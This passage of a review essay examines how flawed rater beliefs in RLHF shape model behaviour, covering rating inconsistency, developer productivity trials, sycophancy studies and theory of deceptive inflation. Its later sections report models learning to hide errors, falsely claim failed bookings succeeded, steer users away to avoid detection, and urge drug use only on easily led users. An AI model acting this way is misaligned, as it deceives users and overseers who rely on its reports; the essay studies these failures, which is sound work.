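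The researchers prove a limit on the damage. Let $\delta$ be the size of the rater's error about the value of one action in one state. Let $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be how much each step counts relative to the step before. If $J$ is the total reward that a trained policy can expect, then

$$J_{\text{mistaken beliefs}} \ge J_{\text{ideal beliefs}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

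A small error does no harm if the best action still looks best. A larger one makes the agent choose the wrong action, which loses at most $\delta$ each time it reaches that state. Because later steps count for less, the total loss is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\delta$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the rater misjudges one action in each of several states, the same bound holds with $\delta$ as the largest error. A more precise bound weights each error by how often the agent reaches that state, so mistakes about rare states add little to the average loss.

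A single chat response has no later steps, so $\gamma$ is 0 and the limit on the loss is $\delta$. The optimist scores response A, "rest, you will be fine", at 0.85 when it is worth 0.4, an error of 0.45. A model trained on this belief would recommend rest instead of response B, "see a doctor", which is worth 0.6. The loss is 0.2, well within the limit.

The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without random mistakes, and that the policy stores a separate choice for each state. Neural networks don't work like this, because a correction in one state can change what they do in another. The researchers therefore ran a simulation in which a robot crossed a small grid with two cliffs between the start and the goal. Some of the robot's moves were random, and the simulated raters assumed a particular rate of random moves. At three of the four rates tested, the robot did best when the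 raters assumed the correct one. When half its moves were random, for example, its average return was −7.4 with correct raters and −8.5 with raters who assumed perfect control, because raters who assumed perfect control taught it to walk close to the cliffs. The exception was the 10% rate, where its average return was 3.1 with raters who assumed perfect control and 1.5 with correct raters.

Because one short video seems able to change ratings, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour. They warn that a company could also use such videos to manipulate raters by leaving out the agent's failures.

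### Ratings without a settled preference

Some ratings may not reflect any lasting belief or value. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used in RLHF have the same problem. People may answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

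One of their datasets, PRISM, contains people's scores for replies from language models. In 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges (20%), the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers examined 44 inconsistencies in which the exchanges were identical. They judged that 25 involved no real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 involved a preference constructed on the spot, as with the answer about West. These figures cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't imply that most ratings reflect no real preference.

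In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the ratings stayed within 15 points, while 17% moved by more than 30. One person rated one version of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and another at 0.

The less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This challenges the logistic choice model, which treats inconsistency as noise around a stable score. But the flips don't show that the new verdicts are right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could partly explain why the more consistent raters saw more harm.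 The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

This suggests that participants in the car experiment may have had no view of the car's abilities until they watched a video. Their expectations would still have shaped their choices, but a different video the next day might have changed those expectations. That would be a problem for a company trying to fill in the belief matrix, which assumes that a rater gives each response one fixed set of probabilities. A rater's probabilities aren't fixed if they think of untreated illness on Monday and a wasted appointment on Tuesday.

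Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Ratings are most likely to be unstable when they involve contested values or several reasonable ways of judging, and advice with uncertain consequences often involves both.

### What raters of language-model responses write

Neither the van study nor the car study used language-model responses, and the work on inconsistent ratings did not measure what raters expected to happen. The closest available evidence is raters' written explanations of their choices.

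Wang and colleagues searched the written reasons in NVIDIA's dataset for common words associated with five qualities. Words about clarity, such as "confusing" or "relevant", appeared in 49.5% of the reasons, words about correctness in 49.4%, length and detail in 31.2%, general helpfulness in 16.5%, and complexity in 9.2%. No category covered consequences, so the counts don't measure how often raters mentioned them. A rater who wrote "inaccurate" may have been worried about what would happen to someone who believed the answer, or may only have been marking an error.

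The reasons also reflect the instructions. Raters had to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Raters of code, whose instructions included checking for sufficient comments, mentioned length and detail more often than raters of general questions (38.0% against 31.3%). Wang and colleagues think the instructions probably caused this difference.

The same instructions required raters to flag and skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so they should not have rated an answer about a cough. The dataset therefore leaves out many of the questions that would have given raters the most reason to think about consequences.

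Researchers can also look at what raters read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes a person who compared two answers about flavourings for beef patties and focused mostly on an odd remark about mayonnaise in the answer they chose. This shows that wording can attract attention, but a rater who reads a phrase closely may still be thinking about what would happen if a user followed the advice.

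An experiment like the one with the car would be more informative. Researchers could tell some raters that one in five lasting coughs is serious and tell others that one in a hundred is. They could then ask everyone how likely they think an untreated illness is, and see whether the two groups choose differently between responses A and B.

### Why false expectations last

Experience corrects some false beliefs but not others. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) explain the difference using what they call a steady state. A person is in a steady state if they choose the best action according to their beliefs and what they then observe gives them no reason to change those beliefs.

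In one example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual every morning because they believe the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises each time, as they expect. They could discover their mistake by skipping a day, but they never do because they believe that would be a disaster.

In another example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras to reduce their number. Local people start breeding cobras for the money, some of the snakes escape, and the population grows. The governor cannot explain this result with his beliefs, so he abandons them and cancels the bounty. He was as wrong as the tribe, but he discovered his mistake because he acted on it.

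A rater who never hears what happened to the user is in a worse position than either. Nothing this rater observes could contradict the optimist's belief that resting carries a 5% risk, or any other belief about that risk. Hearing about some outcomes would not necessarily help. A rater who wrongly thinks that every lasting cough is dangerous will always prefer "see a doctor". If the rater hears only that these users recovered, their recovery will seem to confirm that the appointments were necessary, even if they would have recovered without them.

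The optimist, who recommends rest, would be more like the governor but would learn more slowly, because a 5% risk already allows for some bad outcomes. Suppose the optimist considers only two possibilities, a 5% risk and a 20% risk, and initially thinks the first is 19 times as likely. If the true risk is 20%, the optimist would typically need to hear about roughly 20 users who rested before finding the two equally likely.

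Even endless feedback can fail to correct someone's beliefs if the truth isn't among the possibilities they consider. Halpern and colleagues describe a person choosing repeatedly between two options that each succeed half the time. The person is sure that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. Whichever option they choose eventually looks like the worse one, so they never stop switching.

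## Do ratings given on the spot match how things turn out?

Unlike contractors, chatbot users sometimes learn how the advice they received turned out, and some of them rate it. Anthropic lets users of its chatbot Claude give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings with signs in the same conversations that something had gone wrong.

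### Approval and regret on Claude

The researchers sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They had a Claude model look for three ways a conversation could disempower a user: distorting their picture of reality, making moral judgments for them, or taking over decisions that depended on their values. A conversation counted as potentially disempowering if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's suspicion that colleagues were conspiring against them, or wrote every message the user sent to a partner. They separately counted cases where the harm seemed to have happened, based on the user saying they had acted on the false belief or regretted sending a message.

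Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of harm. Where the harm seemed to have happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average, and most of them kept those beliefs even after ending relationships or losing money. But conversations with signs of regretted actions, or of value judgments that were not really the user's own, received far fewer thumbs-ups than average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

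So ratings seem to fall when users notice that something has gone wrong. But the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the conversation. Someone who tells Claude they regret sending a message is likely to press thumbs-down too, so the low ratings and the signs of regret are partly the same evidence. A user who sent the message, lost a friend and never reopened the conversation would not be counted as regretting it, and any earlier thumbs-up would stand.

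The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them. Each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response. The cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in about one conversation in 2,100, and signs that they had taken actions they regretted in about one in 5,500. The Claude model's classifications were within one level of people's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale had only four levels. A model that confused "mild" with "moderate" could still pass this test, and the comparison of thumbs-ups depends on that boundary.

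A reward model favoured disempowering responses less than users did, but it did not select against them. The researchers generated 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude write up to 32 responses to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses to choose among them. The chosen responses were disempowering about as often as responses picked at random.

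### Before use, after use, or never

Economists sort products by when buyers can judge their quality, which helps to explain when ratings can be trusted. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before they buy (the style of a coat), from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them (the taste of tinned fish). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, because the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

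A single response can have qualities of all three kinds. Anyone can see at once whether a piece of code has comments, and running it shows whether it works. It's harder to tell whether the code saved time, because the programmer doesn't know how long the job would have taken without it. Similarly, recovering after a doctor's appointment doesn't show that the appointment was necessary.

How well a rating matches the outcome also depends on who is judging. A contractor who reads a recipe but doesn't cook it has to guess how it tastes, while a user who cooks it will know by the evening.

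### Code that programmers accept and code that they keep

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, tested whether the suggestions programmers like are the ones that help them. They gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked alone, and others had a language model that either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The models are now several generations old. The table combines results for the two forms of help, except where it names one.

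| Model | Time per task compared with working alone | Typed-in suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied from | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b (smaller) | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b (larger) | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

People working alone took 400 seconds per task, so the larger CodeLlama model cut the time by about a sixth. Yet programmers rated it less helpful than the smaller model and accepted fewer of its suggestions. Many complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code, and some complained that its chat answers were slow. Those answers took about ten seconds to arrive, compared with five for the smaller model. Participants also rated chat as more helpful than autocomplete suggestions, although they performed about equally well with either.

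Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not match their performance, but the evidence is weak. Each version of each model had only 25 to 35 users. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance (p = 0.19), and so could the time saved by the larger one (p = 0.12). GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, so the evidence for a mismatch comes mainly from one unpopular model.

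A slightly later signal did better. The researchers checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama model lasted more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama model, in line with the time saved. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it, so keeping the code for a minute is closer to a judgment after use than accepting it is. Selection may explain part of this result, though, because programmers accepted only one in 20 of the larger CodeLlama model's suggestions, and those may have been its best.

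### Believed and measured speed

A programmer can check within a minute whether code runs, but can't tell from using AI how long the same task would have taken without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured the difference with a randomised trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one.

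The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had shortened it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the researchers allowed AI. Outside experts had also predicted savings, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers. The developers believed AI had sped them up even though the measured times came from their own reports on each task.

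These developers were reasonable judges of time in other ways. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. A developer sees how long every task takes and can learn from hundreds of earlier ones. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so an individual developer can't check whether AI saved time, which makes the saving a credence good. The researchers could measure it only by averaging over many tasks, each randomly assigned to allow AI or not. Some developers also said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for working faster.

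The slowdown itself may not occur in other settings. Becker and colleagues found evidence that it was partly due to the developers working on large, demanding projects they knew deeply, where AI could help less. Fewer than half had used the main AI code editor before the study. They also used tools from early 2025, and much better ones have appeared since.

The group began a larger trial in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that its data are unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably left out people who gained a lot from it. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not time tasks properly when developers ran several AI agents at once. They think developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026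 than a year before, but call their data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. Refusing to work without AI shows strong approval of it, but the developers may have valued comfort as much as speed.

The new data suggest that developers' expectations were partly right. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 6% overall and by 12% where developers had predicted a substantial saving. These figures have the same problems of selection and timing, but if they are roughly right, developers had some idea which tasks suited AI. That is easier to judge than the total saving, because developers can see, for instance, that AI handles one kind of task cleanly and leaves a mess in another.

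METR's more recent pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids asking people to work without AI. It randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because the task is fixed and the result is measurable, researchers can compare the models without relying on anyone's impression. This design shows how much better one model is than the other, but not how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

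### Costs that fall on colleagues

A developer may be right about their own speed and still misjudge the overall result, because other people have to check the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted their work. Usage data from the analytics company Faros AI showed that reviewing those developers' code took much longer than before. By May 2026, Faros data on 22,000 developers showed that the individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than the gains. The gains may still outweigh the harm, since a large percentage increase in a rare kind of incident can be a small loss. The trend alone also doesn't show that AI caused all of the increase.

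*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) offers better evidence on the cause. It uses records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, which made it possible to compare firms that already had the tools with those that did not yet. Developers' coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output rose by less. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of code changes for revision.

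A developer rating an AI tool will probably notice that they code faster, but may never hear about the extra hour a colleague spends reviewing the code.

### Personal advice two weeks later

Reviewers eventually find many of the faults in code, but advice about health, work and relationships is harder to check because people's lives change for many reasons. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed 2,302 people in the UK for the government's AI Security Institute. Each had a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most sought advice about a personal problem, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

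Of those who had sought advice, 76% said they had followed it, and 60% of the hobby group said they had followed their chatbot's suggestions. Well-being was slightly lower in the advice group than in the hobby group immediately after the conversation, but about equal by the second survey. The estimated difference then was −0.02 on a combined score, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04, so any lasting advantage of personal advice over a chat about hobbies was small at most.

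On a five-point scale of how much the advice had made them feel better, participants who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher than those who had not. Their well-being had also improved more. Both patterns were just as strong in the hobby group, so they don't show that people can tell good advice by its results. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. Ratings can therefore match how things turned out without being evidence that the response helped.

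In one comparison, the ratings did match an effect of the responses. The researchers gave some chatbots, chosen at random, personal details about the user so that their advice would be tailored. People followed tailored advice slightly more often than untailored advice (78% against 74%), and those who followed it rated its benefit slightly higher. The group given tailored advice also reported slightly higher well-being at the second survey than the group given untailored advice, though no higher than the hobby group.

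Only some of the ratings people gave straight after the conversation predicted whether they followed the advice. People were more likely to follow it if they had said they intended to or had found it surprising. Their ratings of how valuable it was showed no clear link to whether they did.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and they may have wanted to please the researchers. They also weren't randomly assigned to follow it or not. Questionnaires about mood, anxiety and satisfaction may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of handling one problem at work better. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

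Ratings of advice can also change for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Changes in how useful and competent people found the model depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them. A rating from the fifth day therefore partly reflects familiarity. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly. Readers can judge a justification when they read it, even if they never learn whether the advice was right.

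### Flattering advice

A response can be pleasant to read because it tells users that they have done nothing wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how often language models do this. They chose 2,000 posts in which people described a quarrel to an online forum and asked whether they were at fault, and the forum decided that they were. On average, the eleven models tested said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

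The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum and read a response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, they discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answers were among people who received the flattering version.

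| What participants reported | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

A company that went by the first two rows would choose the flattering model. Whether that is a mistake depends on who was at fault in the quarrels. In the imagined ones, the forum's readers had agreed that the participant's character was in the wrong. But the researchers asked for real quarrels that were ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the flattering model may have given them the better answer.

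The other version had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the second experiment compares flattery with criticism rather than with a neutral response. A balanced response might have earned ratings as high as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions immediately after the conversation, and people who felt unwilling to apologise at the time may have done so a week later. The study therefore shows that higher ratings can go with less willingness to make peace, but it does not show what happened to the relationships.

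Participants would have had trouble correcting for the flattery because they did not seem to recognise it. They described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. The user then has less information for judging the advice, and the other person, who might know better whether an apology was due, does not rate it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like such responses less if the interface made the flattery visible, and propose testing warnings that would do this.

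## What does training on mistaken expectations do to a model?

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study gave higher ratings to the chatbot that flattered them. Training on such ratings does more than copy the raters' mistakes. It searches for responses that score highly, whether because they are good or because raters overrate them.

### How noise turns into bias

Suppose a model writes ten equally good responses, and a rater scores each one with an independent random error. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the rater doesn't overrate responses in general. But the top-rated response is the one with the most positive error, and the rater overrates it by about 1.54 on average. That average would be 0.56 with two responses and 2.51 with a hundred.

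Choosing the top-rated response does no harm in this case, because all ten are equally good. The only effect is that the company thinks its model is better than it is. If the responses also varied in quality with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the top-rated one would be well worth doing. Its score would be about 2.18 above average, and half of that would reflect better quality.

Selection does harm when the rater's errors are larger for worse responses. Suppose five of the ten responses give familiar advice, which the rater correctly scores at 0. The other five give unusual advice worth −1, which the rater scores correctly on average but with the same random error as before. One of the five worse responses still gets the highest score 58% of the time.

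Averaging independent scores from four raters halves the typical error, and so halves how much the winning response is overrated. Fitting a reward model to thousands of choices helps in a similar way, because one rater's mistake barely affects the result. But averaging removes only the errors that raters don't share. If most raters underestimate the danger of a lasting cough, the reward model will learn the same error.

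### When the response raises expectations

Raters can also share an error because they all read the same response. If someone asks about a cough and the response is "Rest, you will be fine", it contains both advice and a forecast, and raters who know little about coughs may believe the forecast.

Suppose the optimist puts the risk of untreated illness at 5% partly because of those last four words, and would put it at 15% if the response were "rest, and see how it goes". With the same utilities as before (1 for an easy recovery, 0.6 for a recovery after some trouble, −2 for an untreated illness), the optimist scores the cautious wording 0.55, the confident wording 0.85 and "see a doctor" 0.6. If the user rests either way, both wordings have the same true value of 0.4. But the optimist prefers the confident one 57% of the time, and a model trained on such choices learns to reassure people.

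A response can make a rater's expectations more accurate, for example by explaining which symptoms make a cough dangerous. But the training signal rises when the rater expects a better outcome, whether or not that expectation has become more accurate.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues give a general account of both problems. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected value of following policy $\pi$, and let $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be the average score that a rater would give to what they see of its behaviour. If the company fits its reward model as though raters saw everything, then with unlimited data RLHF favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. The two quantities differ by the rater's errors:

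$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Here $E^+$ is the average overestimation, counting zero when the rater does not overestimate, and $E^-$ is the average underestimation, counted the same way. The optimist's score of 0.85 for "rest, you will be fine" is 2.85 too high in the 20% of cases that end in untreated illness and 0.15 too low in the rest. So $E^+$ is 0.57, $E^-$ is 0.12, and the score is 0.4 + 0.57 − 0.12 = 0.85.

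Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which in their theorem is the truly best one. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the reference. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $E^-$ and a lower $J$, which means it corrects a rater's low opinion by giving up something more valuable. Their example is a doctoral student who spends their whole weekly hour with an adviser proving how much work they have done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

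Theorem 4.5 states that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and would not have selected the truly best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It assumes that raters follow the logistic choice model given their beliefs, data are unlimited, training finds the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, and the same events always look the same to the rater.

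The proof follows from the equation above. The chosen policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. Either its $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation because its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is also higher, or its $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification because its $J$ is also lower.

### Why a suspicious rater can still teach hiding

In one of the two software-installation examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for installing drivers and can then try to install CUDA. Success adds 10. A failure subtracts 5 if the agent reports it and 6 if the agent hides the error message. After a hidden failure, the log looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after the drivers. A rater who suspects a hidden failure with probability $q$ scores this log at $1 - 6q$ and an open failure at −4. Hiding therefore scores higher whenever $q$ is below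 five sixths, so even a rater who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure will teach it to hide failures.

In the NumPy example, success is worth 5 and failure is worth -1. A silent log can mean success or no attempt, but the agent can prove it succeeded by printing a long log, which the rater dislikes reading.

The table shows what ordinary RLHF and the belief-aware method described earlier learned in Lang and colleagues' four simulations.

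| Task | Rater's view of a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, succeeds half the time | 50% sure it hides a failure | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install, show errors |
| CUDA, succeeds one time in ten | 90% sure it hides a failure | Install, show errors | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, succeeds half the time | 90% sure it means success | Stop after Python | Install quietly | Install quietly |
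| NumPy, succeeds half the time | 10% sure it means success | Install, print long log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

In the first row, hiding errors is worth 3 on average but looks like 4.5 to the rater, while showing them is worth 3.5. Knowing the rater's beliefs did not help there because of the ambiguity described earlier. In the second row, stopping is worth 1 but looks like −4.4 to such a suspicious rater, so the agent learns to attempt an installation where the rater can see it, even though the attempt will probably fail and is worth −2.5. In the third row, the agent gets credit for work it never attempted.

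### Do language models learn to convince instead of being right?

These agents have only a handful of options, and their raters are simulated. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for a similar effect in language models with human evaluators. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The first was trained with a reward model fitted either to votes from Arena, a public website for comparing models, or to people's judgments of similar arguments. The second was rewarded when its code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked code with a few simple tests. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

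| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. The trained story model invented statistics and quotations that sounded more plausible than the original model's. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

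The story results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment's code cut each story so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. In the version with Arena votes, they gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training.

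They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. They also didn't rerun the other story experiment or the programming one, though they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. The remaining finding applies to an extreme case. If neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to find the right answer, training can improve only the argument. A judge of medical advice has general knowledge, but it also doesn't know what happened to the patient, which would settle the matter.

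### Learning which users to mislead

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had co-led an earlier study of this incentive, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

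In one setting, the user asked for a flight or some other booking, and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. This false report improved only the user's expectation, and users rated it before finding out that they had no booking.

The researchers then used another model to remove conversations with harmful behaviour from the training data. This stopped the lying in the booking setting, but the model being trained learned to discourage people from booking, and users who gave up on a trip never discovered that the tool had failed. For example, the model asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

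In another setting, simulated users talked about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded responsible advice, but 2% were easily led and rewarded encouragement to give in. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the total, made little difference in this setting, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. A test that averages over ordinary users can easily miss behaviour aimed at 2% of users.

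Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study cannot show how many real people would. It also used models with at most 27 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. It does show that accurate feedback from almost all raters doesn't protect the few who judge wrongly if the model can identify them. Feedback from contractors is somewhat safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the contractor who will judge its response.

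### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A test with real users came a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish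 a comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

OpenAI's failure to catch the problem before release is better evidence about ratings than the failure in training is. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. If ratings have helped to train a model, good ratings afterwards are weak evidence that the training worked, because the same mistakes by raters can raise ratings both during and after training.

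OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring satisfaction later gives users more time to notice a bad result, but it won't help with users like those in Sharma and colleagues' study who acted on false beliefs, suffered for it and still approved of the conversation.

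### Flattery in 2026

Flattery, or agreeing with the user, is one of three known weaknesses of language models that have got worse, according to a Stanford study described in Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Nearly half of the weaknesses studied disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references.

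Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels, published in *Science* in March 2026, gives a sense of the size of the problem. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the study, reports that people answering requests for advice approved of the asker's behaviour 39% of the time, and that the eleven chatbots did so 49 percentage points more often. Those chatbots are now at least a year old.

Preference training seems to be part of the cause of flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews a comparison of 17 models in which preference training increased flattery, while greater size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. Earlier studies found that larger models flatter more, so the effect of size is unsettled.

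*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training should have this effect. Ideal RLHF with a penalty for straying from the starting model multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's learned reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees with it 10% of the time, and every agreeing response gets a reward 1 higher than every correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta}$, so agreement rises to 23% when $\beta$ is 1 and to 69% when $\beta$ is 3. If corrections get a reward 1 higher instead, agreement falls below 1% when $\beta$ is 3. The starting rate also matters. If agreement gets the higher reward but starts at 0.1%, it rises to only 2% when $\beta$ is 3.

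Strong training can make a model agree more often even if corrections earn higher rewards on average. This can happen when rewards vary among responses of each kind and a few agreeing responses earn extremely high ones. Unusual advice came top so often in the earlier example for the same reason.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or an unjustified challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses higher average scores on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

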